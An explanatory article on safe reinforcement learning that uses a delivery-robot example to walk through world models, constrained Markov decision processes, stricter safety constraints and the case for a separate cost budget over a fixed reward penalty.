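# Safe reinforcement learning with a separate cost signal, and the stop-gradient between cost learning and the world model

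## Background: rewards, policies, gradients and world models

Safe reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains a program, called the agent, to do a task well while keeping some measure of harm within bounds. It builds on ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns by trial and error instead of being given a list of correct actions. After each action, the agent receives a number that rates the immediate result, and it must use many such numbers to find behaviour that does well over the long term.

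### States, actions and returns

A parcel delivery robot on city pavements, for example, acts in a series of time steps. At each step the robot is in a *state*, which covers its position, its battery charge and the positions of nearby people. It takes an *action*, such as a speed and a steering angle. The world then moves to a new state, and the robot receives a *reward*, a number that its designers have defined, such as 10 for each delivered parcel and 0 at every other step. The *policy* is the rule that picks the actions, written as a probability distribution $\pi(a \mid s)$ over the actions $a$ available in state $s$. If the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, the set-up is a Markov decision process.

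Training aims at the total reward over time, usually with a discount on later rewards. This total is the *return*:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward counts now. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) uses a drone that serves network users to explain why total reward matters. When the drone's battery is low, hovering over a crowd earns a high reward immediately, but leaving to recharge may earn more overall.

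The delivery robot can face the same choice. Suppose it is at a customer's door with an almost empty battery. If it hands over the parcel now, it earns 10 and then breaks down, so its return is 10. If it recharges first, it delivers this parcel three steps later and another one two steps after that. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the return from recharging is $0.9^3 \times 10 + 0.9^5 \times 10 \approx 13.2$, so recharging is better. With $\gamma = 0.5$, that return falls to about 1.6, so delivering now is better. Agents that have to look far ahead therefore use values of $\gamma$ close to 1. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) set $\gamma$ to 0.997 for their agent Dreamer in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, so a reward about 230 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one.

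The *value function* $V^\pi(s)$ is the average return the robot can expect if it starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ from there. The agent does not know this function and has to learn an estimate of it. In actor-critic methods the *actor* is the policy and the *critic* is the learned estimate of value. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, gives a simple rule for improving such an estimate after each step from $s$ to the next state $s'$:

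$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta \big( r + \gamma V(s') - V(s) \big)$$

Suppose the critic values a street corner at 8. The robot moves on, receives a reward of 0 and reaches a doorstep that the critic values at 10. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the new estimate for the corner is $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$. This is 1 higher than the old estimate, and the critic raises its value by a fraction $\eta$ of that difference. The actor can learn from the same difference. Here it is positive, meaning the action led to a better result than the critic predicted, so training makes that action more likely at that corner. A negative difference would make it less likely.

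This reward does not account for the people whom the robot forces off the pavement. To account for them, safe reinforcement learning often adds a second number at each step, called the *cost*. For example, the cost could be 1 if the robot comes within half a metre of somebody and 0 otherwise.

### Losses and gradients

A robot with a camera encounters too many different states to store a value for each one in a table, so its actor and critic are neural networks. These are long chains of simple arithmetic whose output depends on millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how bad the current output is. For the critic, the loss can be the squared difference between its estimate for the corner (8) and the value estimated from experience (9).

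*Gradient descent* is the usual way to make the adjustment. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight. Each slope gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up a little while the others stayed put. Moving every weight a short way against its slope lowers the loss, provided the move is small enough:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_k)$$

Here $\theta_k$ stands for all the weights after $k$ updates, $L$ is the loss, and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of each update.

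*Backpropagation* computes the slopes for all the weights in one pass. A network is a composition of functions, so the chain rule of calculus gives the slope for any weight as the product of the local slopes along the path from that weight to the loss, or the sum of these products if there are several paths. Backpropagation starts at the loss and works back layer by layer, reusing the products it has already computed. If no path leads from a weight to the loss, its slope is zero, and gradient descent on that loss leaves the weight unchanged.

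### Two losses on the same layers

Neural networks often compute several outputs from the same early layers. These shared layers turn the raw input into a list of numbers called the *representation*. Each of several small networks on top of them, called *prediction heads*, takes this list as input and predicts one thing.

The smallest possible case has one shared weight $w$ and two heads with one weight each. For an input $x$ the shared layer computes $z = wx$. The reward head predicts $\hat r = az$ and the cost head predicts $\hat c = bz$. Training minimises the sum of their losses:

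$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(\hat r - r)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(\hat c - c)^2$$

The chain rule then gives three slopes:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = (\hat r - r)\,z, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = (\hat c - c)\,z, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \big( (\hat r - r)\,a + (\hat c - c)\,b \big)\,x$$

The slope for each head's weight contains only that head's error. The slope for the shared weight contains both.

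Suppose $x$, $w$, $a$ and $b$ are all 1, the true reward is 1 and the true cost is 0. The reward prediction is then exactly right, and the cost prediction is too high by 1. One update with $\eta = 0.1$ leaves $a$ unchanged and moves both $b$ and $w$ from 1 to 0.9. The cost prediction improves from 1 to 0.81, but the reward prediction falls from 1 to 0.9 because the input to the reward head has changed, even though the head itself has not. If we block the cost loss from reaching $w$, the same update improves the cost prediction only to 0.9 but leaves the reward prediction exact.

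In this example, the shared update would have helped both heads if the reward prediction had also been too high, because both errors would have moved $w$ in the same direction. The damage may also be temporary, since the reward loss starts to push $w$ back as soon as the reward prediction is off. And a real representation holds hundreds or thousands of numbers, which leaves room for different kinds of information. Still, as long as both losses reach the shared layers, each changes the representation the other head uses. A multiplier on one loss changes their relative influence. For example, multiplying the cost loss by 10 makes its gradient with respect to $w$ ten times as large.

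It is not settled whether sharing is worth this interference, even for actors and critics. Murphy's overview describes a single network with two heads as common practice, and mentions a system, Amago, that continually rescales the two losses so that fixed multipliers keep working as the losses grow or shrink. The overview also cites a 2025 argument for separate networks, because the actor and critic need to extract different features from the input.

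### World models

Learning by trial and error takes a lot of experience. Murphy cites an OpenAI robot hand that needed 100 years of simulated data to learn to manipulate a Rubik's cube. A delivery robot cannot gather that much experience among pedestrians. One remedy is to learn a *world model*, a network that predicts the results of actions, and let the agent practise inside it. *DreamerNav* applies this approach to robots navigating changing indoor spaces.

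Dreamer is a family of agents of this kind. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still uses its third version, DreamerV3, as the representative example. As Hafner and colleagues describe it, the world model starts with an *encoder*, which compresses the current observation $x_t$, such as a camera image, into a short code $z_t$. A second network keeps a memory $h_t$, which it updates at each step with the latest code and action. The memory matters because one image rarely shows the whole situation. For example, a pedestrian who has just walked behind a parked van is not in the image but may be about to step out again. The code and memory together form the *latent state*.

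The *latent dynamics* predict the next code from the memory alone, without the next image:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)$$

Three prediction heads take the latent state as input. One predicts the reward, one predicts whether the episode continues, and a larger one, the decoder, reconstructs the image. The whole model is trained end to end to minimise the sum of these three errors and additional terms that bring the predicted codes and the encoder's codes closer to each other. The encoder is therefore a shared layer, as in the toy example, and errors in reconstructing the image, predicting the reward and predicting the end of the episode all change it.

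*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), which introduced the second version of Dreamer, explains that predicting compact codes instead of images is faster because the agent can run thousands of sequences in parallel without generating any images. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) describes the model's two modes. During training on recorded experience, the encoder has the actual observation for each step, but during imagination there are no observations, so the latent dynamics have to supply every next state.

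An *imagined trajectory* starts from a recorded moment, such as the robot's approach to a crossing. The actor picks an action based on the latent state, the dynamics predict the next latent state, the reward head predicts the reward, and the actor picks again. DreamerV3 predicts 16 steps ahead and uses the critic's estimate for all rewards beyond that. Its actor and critic learn from these trajectories. Meanwhile, the agent keeps acting in the real environment, and the new recordings improve the world model. These recordings are needed because, as Murphy explains, a policy that trains in a fixed model can end up in states for which the model has no data, and its predictions there are unreliable.

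The method works on hard problems. DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human examples. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, September 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, the first agent to collect diamonds after learning only from recorded data.

An agent can also use a world model to plan each time it chooses an action. It simulates many action sequences from the current state, scores each one by its predicted rewards, takes the first action of the best sequence, and then plans again. Murphy notes that this is much slower than using a trained actor. However, the same world model can be used with any reward function, which is useful when the constraints on the agent change.

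In both uses the predictions replace real feedback. An actor trained on imagined rewards will optimize for the reward head's mistakes as well as its correct predictions. It also chooses its actions from the latent state, so it cannot respond to anything the encoder has discarded. The choice of losses that train the encoder therefore matters a great deal. Hafner and colleagues tested this on 14 tasks by blocking gradients into the representation. One variant blocked the gradients from reward and value prediction, and another blocked those from image reconstruction. Dreamer's performance depended mostly on the reconstruction gradients. Their experiment had no cost signal, though, and the result for reward may not hold for cost. For example, the few pixels that show a child's foot at the kerb add little to the reconstruction error but could determine the cost.

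The designers of a delivery robot with a cost signal must decide how cost enters the policy's objective. They can subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward, or they can maximize reward among policies whose expected total cost stays within a fixed budget. The second problem is called a constrained Markov decision process.

If the robot trains on experience simulated by its world model, the model needs a *cost head*, a small network with its own loss that predicts the immediate cost from the latent state. The designers must then decide whether this cost loss should also change the shared encoder, or whether an operation such as a stop-gradient should confine it to the head. The cost loss measures the error in predicting the cost, which records the harm that the robot does. A robot that constantly runs into people can therefore have a very high cost and a cost loss close to zero, if its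 cost head predicts every collision correctly.

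## The constrained decision problem: maximise reward within a cost budget

Eitan Altman set out the theory of constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs) in a 1999 book of that name, and much of safe reinforcement learning still starts from Altman's definition. If $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$, a policy $\pi$ has these expected totals:

$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\Big], \qquad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c_t\Big]$$

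The averages cover everything random: the starting state, the policy's choice of actions and the way the world responds. With a cost budget $d$, the problem is

$$\max_\pi \; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

A policy that meets the condition is *feasible*. No amount of reward makes up for exceeding the budget, and a feasible policy gains nothing by staying further below it. If every policy exceeds the budget, the problem has no solution.

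A delivery robot might have one budget for steps spent close to people and another for energy. In *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process*, Jiang and Ye (2024) formulate the general case with $K$ costs, each with its own limit, and a feasible policy must meet all $K$ limits. They also point out that a minimum requirement can be rewritten as a budget. For example, requiring the robot to keep its lights on for most of the trip is the same as limiting the time its lights are off.

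Definitions differ in how they add up the cost. Jiang and Ye use a discounted sum over an infinite horizon, as above. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) uses an undiscounted sum over an episode of fixed length.

### Two routes to a customer

Suppose the robot can reach a customer by two routes. The fast route follows a busy pavement. The parcel arrives on time, which earns a reward of 10, but the robot spends four steps within half a metre of a person, which adds a cost of 4. The slow route uses an empty back street and has a reward of 6 and a cost of 0. The cost budget is 1 per trip. Each trip is one episode, with no discounting.

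Always taking the fast route exceeds the budget of 1, while always taking the slow route earns 6 and uses none of it. If the robot takes the fast route with probability $p$, its expected reward is $10p + 6(1-p) = 6 + 4p$ and its expected cost is $4p$. The budget therefore requires $p \le 1/4$. Since reward rises with $p$, the best policy takes the fast route on a quarter of trips, for an expected reward of 7 and an expected cost of 1.

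Without a budget, randomising could not help, because a mixture of two routes never yields more reward than the better one. With the budget, the robot can't take the better route every time, but it can take it sometimes without exceeding the budget. This raises its average reward above 6, the most that a policy with a fixed choice can get.

The best choice at one place can also depend on what happens elsewhere. Suppose half of all trips now start from a second depot, which has only a harmless route. The average cost over all trips is then $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 4p$, so the robot can take the fast route from the first depot half the time instead of a quarter, even though nothing about that depot or its pedestrians has changed. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on the theory, gives a similar example and contrasts it with ordinary Markov decision processes, in which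 a single deterministic policy is best from every starting state.

According to the same post, randomising is hard to defend in some applications, such as autonomous driving, where people will ask why the system made a particular choice. But requiring a deterministic policy loses reward and makes the problem much harder to compute. Even checking whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known for the general case.

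### Occupancy measures and the linear programme

The two-route problem has one decision. When a known Markov decision process has many states and steps, the usual approach is to work backwards from the end and pick the best action in each state. *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) explains that this approach fails under a cost budget because the best policy may have to randomise, so a state may have no single best action.

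The solution is to change the unknowns. Instead of searching over action probabilities, we can search over how often the policy takes each action in each state. This is the *occupancy measure*:

$$q(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, P_\pi(s_t = s, a_t = a)$$

Each visit to $s$ with action $a$ contributes its reward and its cost, so the totals are $J_R = \sum q(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ and $J_C = \sum q(s,a)\,c(s,a)$. Both are linear in $q$ but generally not in the action probabilities, because an early choice changes which states come later.

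Not every table of numbers is a possible occupancy measure, since the robot can only leave a state as often as it gets there. If $\mu(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$, the full problem is

$$\max_{q \ge 0} \; \sum_{s,a} q(s,a)\, r(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} q(s,a)\, c(s,a) \le d$$

$$\text{and} \quad \sum_a q(s,a) = \mu(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\, q(s',a') \quad \text{for every } s$$

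The last line counts the visits to $s$ as starts plus discounted arrivals from other states. Everything here is linear, so this is a *linear programme*, a kind of problem that standard software solves efficiently. Further costs add one line each. The policy then follows from the solution by division, as *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024) sets out for episodes of fixed length:

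$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{q(s,a)}{\sum_b q(s,b)}$$

For the two routes, the programme maximises $10\,q_{\text{fast}} + 6\,q_{\text{slow}}$ subject to $4\,q_{\text{fast}} \le 1$ and $q_{\text{fast}} + q_{\text{slow}} = 1$. Its solution is $q_{\text{fast}} = 0.25$ and $q_{\text{slow}} = 0.75$.

The possible occupancy measures form a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. A linear objective always has a maximum at a corner, so without a budget a deterministic policy is enough. The budget cuts through the solid and creates new corners along the cut. These correspond to randomised policies, so the best policy within the budget may have to be random. In the two-route problem, the solid is a line from "always slow" to "always fast", and the cut falls a quarter of the way along it.

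An optimal policy needs little randomness when there are few constraints. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that, under mild conditions, an optimal policy needs to randomise in at most $K$ states when there are $K$ limits on long-run average cost. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) gives a related bound for average costs. If $r$ independent limits are reached at the optimum, a mixture of at most $r+1$ deterministic policies is enough.

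The programme needs a finite list of states and known rewards, costs and transition probabilities. Jiang and Ye remove the need for known values by solving the programme repeatedly with estimates from samples. The number of samples their algorithm needs to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward, while exceeding each budget by at most $\varepsilon$, grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ in earlier guarantees. The algorithm still keeps a table of states, so the guarantee does not apply to the neural networks of a robot that uses a camera.

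### What an expected budget lets through

In the two-route problem, the best policy has a cost of 4, four times the budget, on a quarter of its trips. It is still feasible because the budget applies to the average. Averaging also allows rare disasters. A collision with a cost of 1,000 that happens once in 2,000 trips adds only 0.5 to the expected cost. *SteinGate* (2026) criticises limits on expected cost in general because many safe runs can balance out a few catastrophic ones.

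Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured the problem in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. They trained five standard algorithms with a cost budget of 25 per episode and ran each final policy on three navigation tasks, though not every algorithm on every task. The worst tenth of episodes had an average cost of 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. In eight of the nine combinations of algorithm and task, the mean cost was over budget too, so most of the excess is not a fault of the definition. In the ninth, an algorithm called CPO had a mean cost of 19, within the budget, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139.

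Discounting causes a different mismatch. Tetteh and Fleming note that the implementations train their value functions on discounted totals, whereas the evaluation adds up the raw cost of each 1,000-step episode. Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$ and a robot has zero cost for 900 steps, then a cost of 1 at each of the last 100. The raw total is 100, but the discounted total from the start is less than 0.01.

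The budget must also be converted from a raw total to a discounted one. A raw budget of 25 over 1,000 steps is 0.025 per step, which corresponds to a discounted total of about 2.5 only if the cost is spread evenly. In practice the mismatch is less stark than the example suggests, because a cost critic also estimates future cost from states late in the episode, and some algorithms adjust the weight on cost using raw episode totals. A policy that satisfies the discounted constraint may still exceed the raw budget used in reported results.

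The hardest case is a harm that the designers left out. A common kind of cost, described by As and colleagues, is 1 in a set of harmful states and 0 elsewhere, and somebody has to specify that set. Suppose the robot's designers include closeness to pedestrians but forget cyclists, and a third route, along a cycle lane, has a reward of 9 and a recorded cost of 0. The best policy now takes the cycle lane on three quarters of trips and the busy pavement on the rest, for a reward of 9.25 and a cost of 1. It never uses the back street. Without a cost signal, the robot would always have taken the pavement, so the constraint is what sends it towards the cyclists. With a smaller budget, it would use the cycle lane even more.

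### Stricter kinds of constraint

Researchers have proposed many alternatives to a budget on expected cost. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven common formulations and work out which can replace others. The table gives the main types and the best reward each allows with the original two routes. $C$ is the total cost of an episode, the budget is $d = 1$, the tail is the worst tenth of episodes ($\alpha = 0.1$), and the permitted chance of an unsafe trip is $\delta = 0.05$. A state is unsafe if someone is within half a metre.

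| Constraint | Formal condition | Best reward |
|---|---|---|
| Expected budget | $\mathbb{E}[C] \le d$ | 7 |
| Tail risk | $\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le d$ | 6.1 |
| Chance constraint | $P(s_t \in S_{\text{unsafe}} \text{ for some } t) \le \delta$ | 6.2 |
| Almost-sure budget | $P(C \le d) = 1$ | 6 |
| Per-state limit | $P(c_t \le \xi) = 1$ for every $t$ | 6 if $\xi = 0$; 10 if $\xi = 1$ |
| Reachability | $V(s_0) \ge 0$, with $V$ the worst future safety margin under the safest policy | 6 |
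| Shielding | $\pi(a \mid s) = 0$ for every $a \notin A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ | 6 |

**Tail risk.** Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha} \int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F_C^{-1}(u)\, du$$

Here $F_C^{-1}(u)$ is the cost at quantile $u$, so the worst tenth begins at $u = 0.9$. With 100 test episodes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the estimate is the mean of the ten highest costs. In the two-route problem, the robot can take the fast route on only 2.5% of trips, because at that rate fast trips make up a quarter of the worst tenth and bring its average cost to 1. Individual trips can still go over budget.

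A tail constraint is also harder to satisfy in training. On one navigation task, Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of stricter or tail-aware methods, and reward collapsed before the tail came within budget. On two tasks that limit the speed of simulated walking robots, several methods succeeded without that collapse. They suggest that the difference depends on how often a policy can produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding.

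**Chance constraints** limit how likely an episode is to contain any unsafe state. An expected budget can imply such a limit, because the probability of at least one unsafe step is never more than the expected number of unsafe steps. A budget of 0.05 unsafe steps per trip therefore guarantees at most a 5% chance of an unsafe trip, while a budget of 25 gives no useful bound. The 0.05 budget is stricter than necessary, though. Each fast trip has four unsafe steps, so this budget allows the fast route on only 1.25% of trips, whereas the chance constraint allows it on 5%. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise notes that a suitable cost can imply the probabilistic constraint but that the two formulations are not equivalent.

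**Almost-sure budgets** apply to every episode that has any chance of happening, so the robot can no longer balance a bad trip with good ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) shows that a policy needs memory to handle such a budget. In its smallest example, going left brings reward and one unit of damage, and going right ends the episode. With a budget of $\Delta$ units, the best policy goes left $\Delta$ times and then right. A policy that sees only the current state cannot do this, because the state is the same each time.

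They fix this by adding the remaining budget $k$ to the state and subtracting each unit of damage from $k$. The agent then needs no other memory. Each state and action also has a smallest remaining budget, $k_*(s,a)$, with which the agent can still be sure of finishing within the limit. This minimum depends only on which outcomes are possible, so a one-in-a-million collision counts as much as a certain one. *Saute RL* (2022) also adds the budget to the state and describes its almost-sure constraint as much stronger than average or CVaR constraints.

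**Per-state limits** apply to each step separately. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses them as a limit on the highest cost in a trajectory. A per-state limit can be looser than a budget. The fast route has a total cost of 4 because four of its steps cost 1 each, so a limit of 1 per step lets the robot take that route every time. But Wachi and colleagues show that if the limit at each step is whatever remains of the budget, the per-state condition is the same as an almost-sure budget. In *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning with Pixel Observations*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that the expected budget is too weak for this kind of safety. They cap the number of unsafe states in a trajectory and aim to bring the cap towards zero.

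**Reachability.** Imagine the robot 80 centimetres from a pedestrian, moving towards them at a speed from which it needs a metre to stop. Its cost is still 0, but it can no longer avoid coming too close. Reachability analysis treats this state as unsafe already. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, use a safety margin $g(s)$ that is negative in failure states. The value of a state is the lowest margin the agent will ever reach if it acts as safely as possible and disturbances are as bad as possible:

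$$V(s) = \max_{\pi} \; \min_{\text{disturbances}} \; \min_{t \ge 0} \; g(s_t)$$

The states with $V(s) \ge 0$ form the *viability kernel*, the set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. An agent that starts in the kernel must still choose actions that keep it there.

**Shielding** enforces a constraint by blocking actions. One natural choice for $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ is the set of actions certain to lead to a state in the viability kernel. Castellano and colleagues prove that, for an almost-sure budget, the feasible policies are exactly those that never take an action with $k_*(s,a) > k$. A related method, the safety filter, replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, and some versions judge safety from a world model's latent state. Rao and colleagues warn that the filter's interventions become jerky if the underlying policy ignores safety and keeps heading for the boundary.

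Wachi and colleagues observe that constraints that must hold with probability 1 usually give more safety and less reward, and the table shows the same pattern for a zero-tolerance limit. None of these alternatives fixes the cycle-lane problem, because each relies on a cost function, a margin or a set of unsafe states that somebody has specified, and any of these can leave out cyclists.

### Safety of the final policy and safety during training

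The CMDP describes what a good policy is and leaves open how the agent finds it. Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPO*, make the gap explicit. Training produces a series of policies $\pi_0, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_{\text{last}}$. The usual constraint is $J_C(\pi_{\text{last}}) \le d$, but the harm done along the way is proportional to

$$\sum_i J_C(\pi_i)$$

Suppose the delivery robot begins by choosing its route with a coin toss and, over 1,000 trips, steadily lowers its use of the fast route from a half to a quarter. The final policy is exactly on budget, but the expected cost over those trips is about 1,500, which is 500 more than if the robot had used that policy from the start.

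Training could require $J_C(\pi_i) \le d$ for every $i$, or a per-state limit at every step. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) takes the strict view that constraints must hold with probability 1, even during learning. Wachi and colleagues find that algorithms with safety guarantees during training typically use per-state limits, while those that aim for safety only after convergence usually use a total budget. Castellano and colleagues criticise algorithms of the second kind because they may violate constraints an unbounded number of times during training.

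Guaranteeing safety during training requires some prior knowledge. A robot with no information about its brakes cannot predict whether its first approach to a pedestrian will be safe. Designers can supply a cautious starting policy or a known set of safe actions. They can also train on recorded data without new contact with the real environment, although the resulting policy may still be unsafe once it runs. Yarden As and colleagues use a world model so that many of the agent's unsafe events occur in imagined trajectories. The model still has to learn from real steps, and some of those will be unsafe.

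## Why a separate cost instead of a penalty in the reward

The simplest way to make the delivery robot keep its distance from people is to subtract something from its reward whenever it comes too close. With a fixed penalty $\lambda$, the reward at each step becomes $r_t - \lambda c_t$, and training maximises

$$J_R(\pi) - \lambda J_C(\pi)$$

Putting the penalty in the reward gives an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so any standard algorithm can solve it. The penalty $\lambda$ is the amount of reward that makes up for one unit of cost.

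In *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*, Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022) give the usual argument for keeping reward and cost separate. Balancing a task against safety within one reward is hard, and elaborate rewards that try to cover safety can have side effects that appear only once the system is in use. The strength of this argument depends on the problem.

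### The two routes with a fixed penalty

The fast route has a reward of 10 and a cost of 4, so with the penalty it is worth $10 - 4\lambda$. The slow route is worth 6. If the robot takes the fast route with probability $p$, the penalised objective is

$$6 + 4p\,(1 - \lambda)$$

If $\lambda$ is below 1, the robot always takes the fast route, and its expected cost is 4, which exceeds the budget of 1. If $\lambda$ is above 1, it always takes the slow route and earns 6, although 7 is possible within the budget. If $\lambda$ is exactly 1, every mixture of the two routes scores 6 after the penalty. The best policy within the budget, which takes the fast route on a quarter of trips, therefore scores the same as taking the fast route every time.

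The same thing happens in larger problems. The penalised problem has no budget, so at least one deterministic policy, at an original corner of the solid of occupancy measures, is always optimal. If the best policy within the budget has to randomise, no value of $\lambda$ makes it the only optimal policy.

In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Csaba Szepesvári calls the contrary belief the "scalarization fallacy" and compares it to a mistake in rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who picks each move with equal probability, every strategy has the same expected winnings, but only playing the same way is safe if the opponent can adapt. Likewise, $p = 1/4$ is the only mixture that uses exactly the full budget and so gives no reason to change $\lambda$.

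### When a fixed penalty is enough

A fixed penalty works if the best policy within the budget is deterministic and lies at one of the original corners. Suppose the robot can also go through a park, with a reward of 7.5 and a cost of 1. The best policy is now to always go through the park, and any $\lambda$ between about 0.83 and 1.5 produces that policy.

If the park's reward is only 6.5, randomising between the other two routes is better, since that earns 7. But if the designers rule out randomising so that they can explain each choice, the park is the best route they can allow. No penalty selects it, because it beats the slow route only if $\lambda$ is below 0.5 and the fast route only if $\lambda$ is above about 1.17.

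In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning and explain this failure in general terms. If we plot the best achievable performance against the constraint level, a fixed weight can reach only the points on the curve's convex envelope. Their example is to minimise $\cos x$ subject to $\sin x \le \epsilon$, with $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$. The solution is $x = \arcsin \epsilon$, but every fixed weight leads to 0 or $\pi/2$. This is worse than the tie between the two routes, because here the solution is never among the tied options. Policies that can randomise freely do not have this problem, since mixing them makes the curve convex.

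A fixed penalty can also select a randomised policy if something else in the objective breaks the tie. Some algorithms, including the one that Hogewind and colleagues build on, add a bonus for randomness. With a bonus of $\beta$ times the entropy of the route choice, the robot's best probability of taking the fast route is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{4(\lambda - 1)/\beta}}$$

With $\beta = 1$, a penalty of about 1.27 gives exactly $p = 1/4$. With a smaller bonus, the penalty has to be very precise. If $\beta = 0.1$, the right penalty is about 1.03, while a penalty of 1 gives $p = 1/2$ and a penalty of 1.1 gives about 1/50.

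*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) proves a result of this kind for language models, where the constraint limits how far the mix of perspectives in a model's answers may be from a target mix. The objective is strictly concave, so it has a single best solution. For every positive tolerance that the unconstrained optimum would exceed, some fixed penalty weight gives the same solution as the constraint. If the mix must match exactly, a finite weight is generally not enough. Ramirez and colleagues give a similar condition for convex problems in general, but point out that designers rarely know the right weight in advance.

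Another option is to penalise only the excess over the budget. According to *CSPO* (2026), smooth penalties of this kind typically need an infinite coefficient to match the constrained problem exactly, while some penalties with a kink can match it with a finite one. In the two-route example, with a quadratic penalty of $\rho\,(J_C - 1)^2$ on any excess, the robot's best policy exceeds the budget by $1/(2\rho)$, which is above zero for any finite $\rho$. With a penalty of $\rho\,(J_C - 1)$ on any excess, each unit of excess earns 1 and loses $\rho$, so any $\rho$ above 1 gives exactly $p = 1/4$. *CSPO* warns that in practice large coefficients can make gradients noisier and policies too cautious.

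*Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) uses a quadratic penalty on violations and gives guarantees for it. Part of the proof shows that the penalty preserves "hidden convexity", meaning that the problem is convex in the occupancy measure even though it is not convex in the policy's parameters. Methods like this still need a separate cost, because they compare an estimate of the total cost with a budget. Ramirez and colleagues exempt them from their criticism for a similar reason.

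*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a way to put the excess into the reward. The state includes the cost so far, and the reward stays unchanged until an episode goes over budget. The reward at that step includes a penalty for all the cost so far, and each later reward includes a penalty for any new cost. The method's inventors claim that it can handle limits on expected cost. In the two-route example without discounting, however, the fast route is still worth $10 - 4\lambda$ and the slow route 6, so the robot's choice still changes at $\lambda = 1$.

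### Budgets and exchange rates in practice

Even where the right fixed penalty exists, designers have to find it. The practical case for a separate cost assumes that it is easier to set a limit on the cost than to decide how much reward each unit of cost should cancel. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a simulated agent that had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off forbidden terrain 99% of the time and not running out of energy 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty weights for each requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward.

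With only the marker requirement, all seven weights produced agents that met it, and many of these agents also did the main task well. With two requirements, only 2 of 49 weight combinations produced a good policy that met both. With all three, none of the 343 did.

Their alternative is to define each cost as 1 when a behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise. The average cost per step is the fraction of time the agent spends on that behaviour, so a requirement to stay off forbidden terrain 99% of the time becomes a budget of 0.01. When they trained agents using an adaptive weight and one such constraint at a time, the agents met each constraint and solved the task.

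Ramirez and colleagues found a similar difference in an ordinary classification task, where the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed penalties spanning six orders of magnitude, and none came within one percentage point of the target. When they used the same 20 values as step sizes for an adaptive weight, 15 reached the target. Accuracy at the target was 84% with the adaptive weight, compared with 74% for the closest fixed penalty. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a penalty that worked, but each attempt takes a full training run.

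Budgets can also be hard to choose. Roy and colleagues mention earlier research in which the experimenters first had to train an agent without constraints to learn what totals were typical. Sometimes the exchange rate between reward and cost is known, as when the robot's reward is measured in money and its electricity has a price. Subtracting the price of the energy from the reward is then correct, and an energy budget would be arbitrary. Ramirez and colleagues recommend penalties for such preferences and constraints for non-negotiable requirements.

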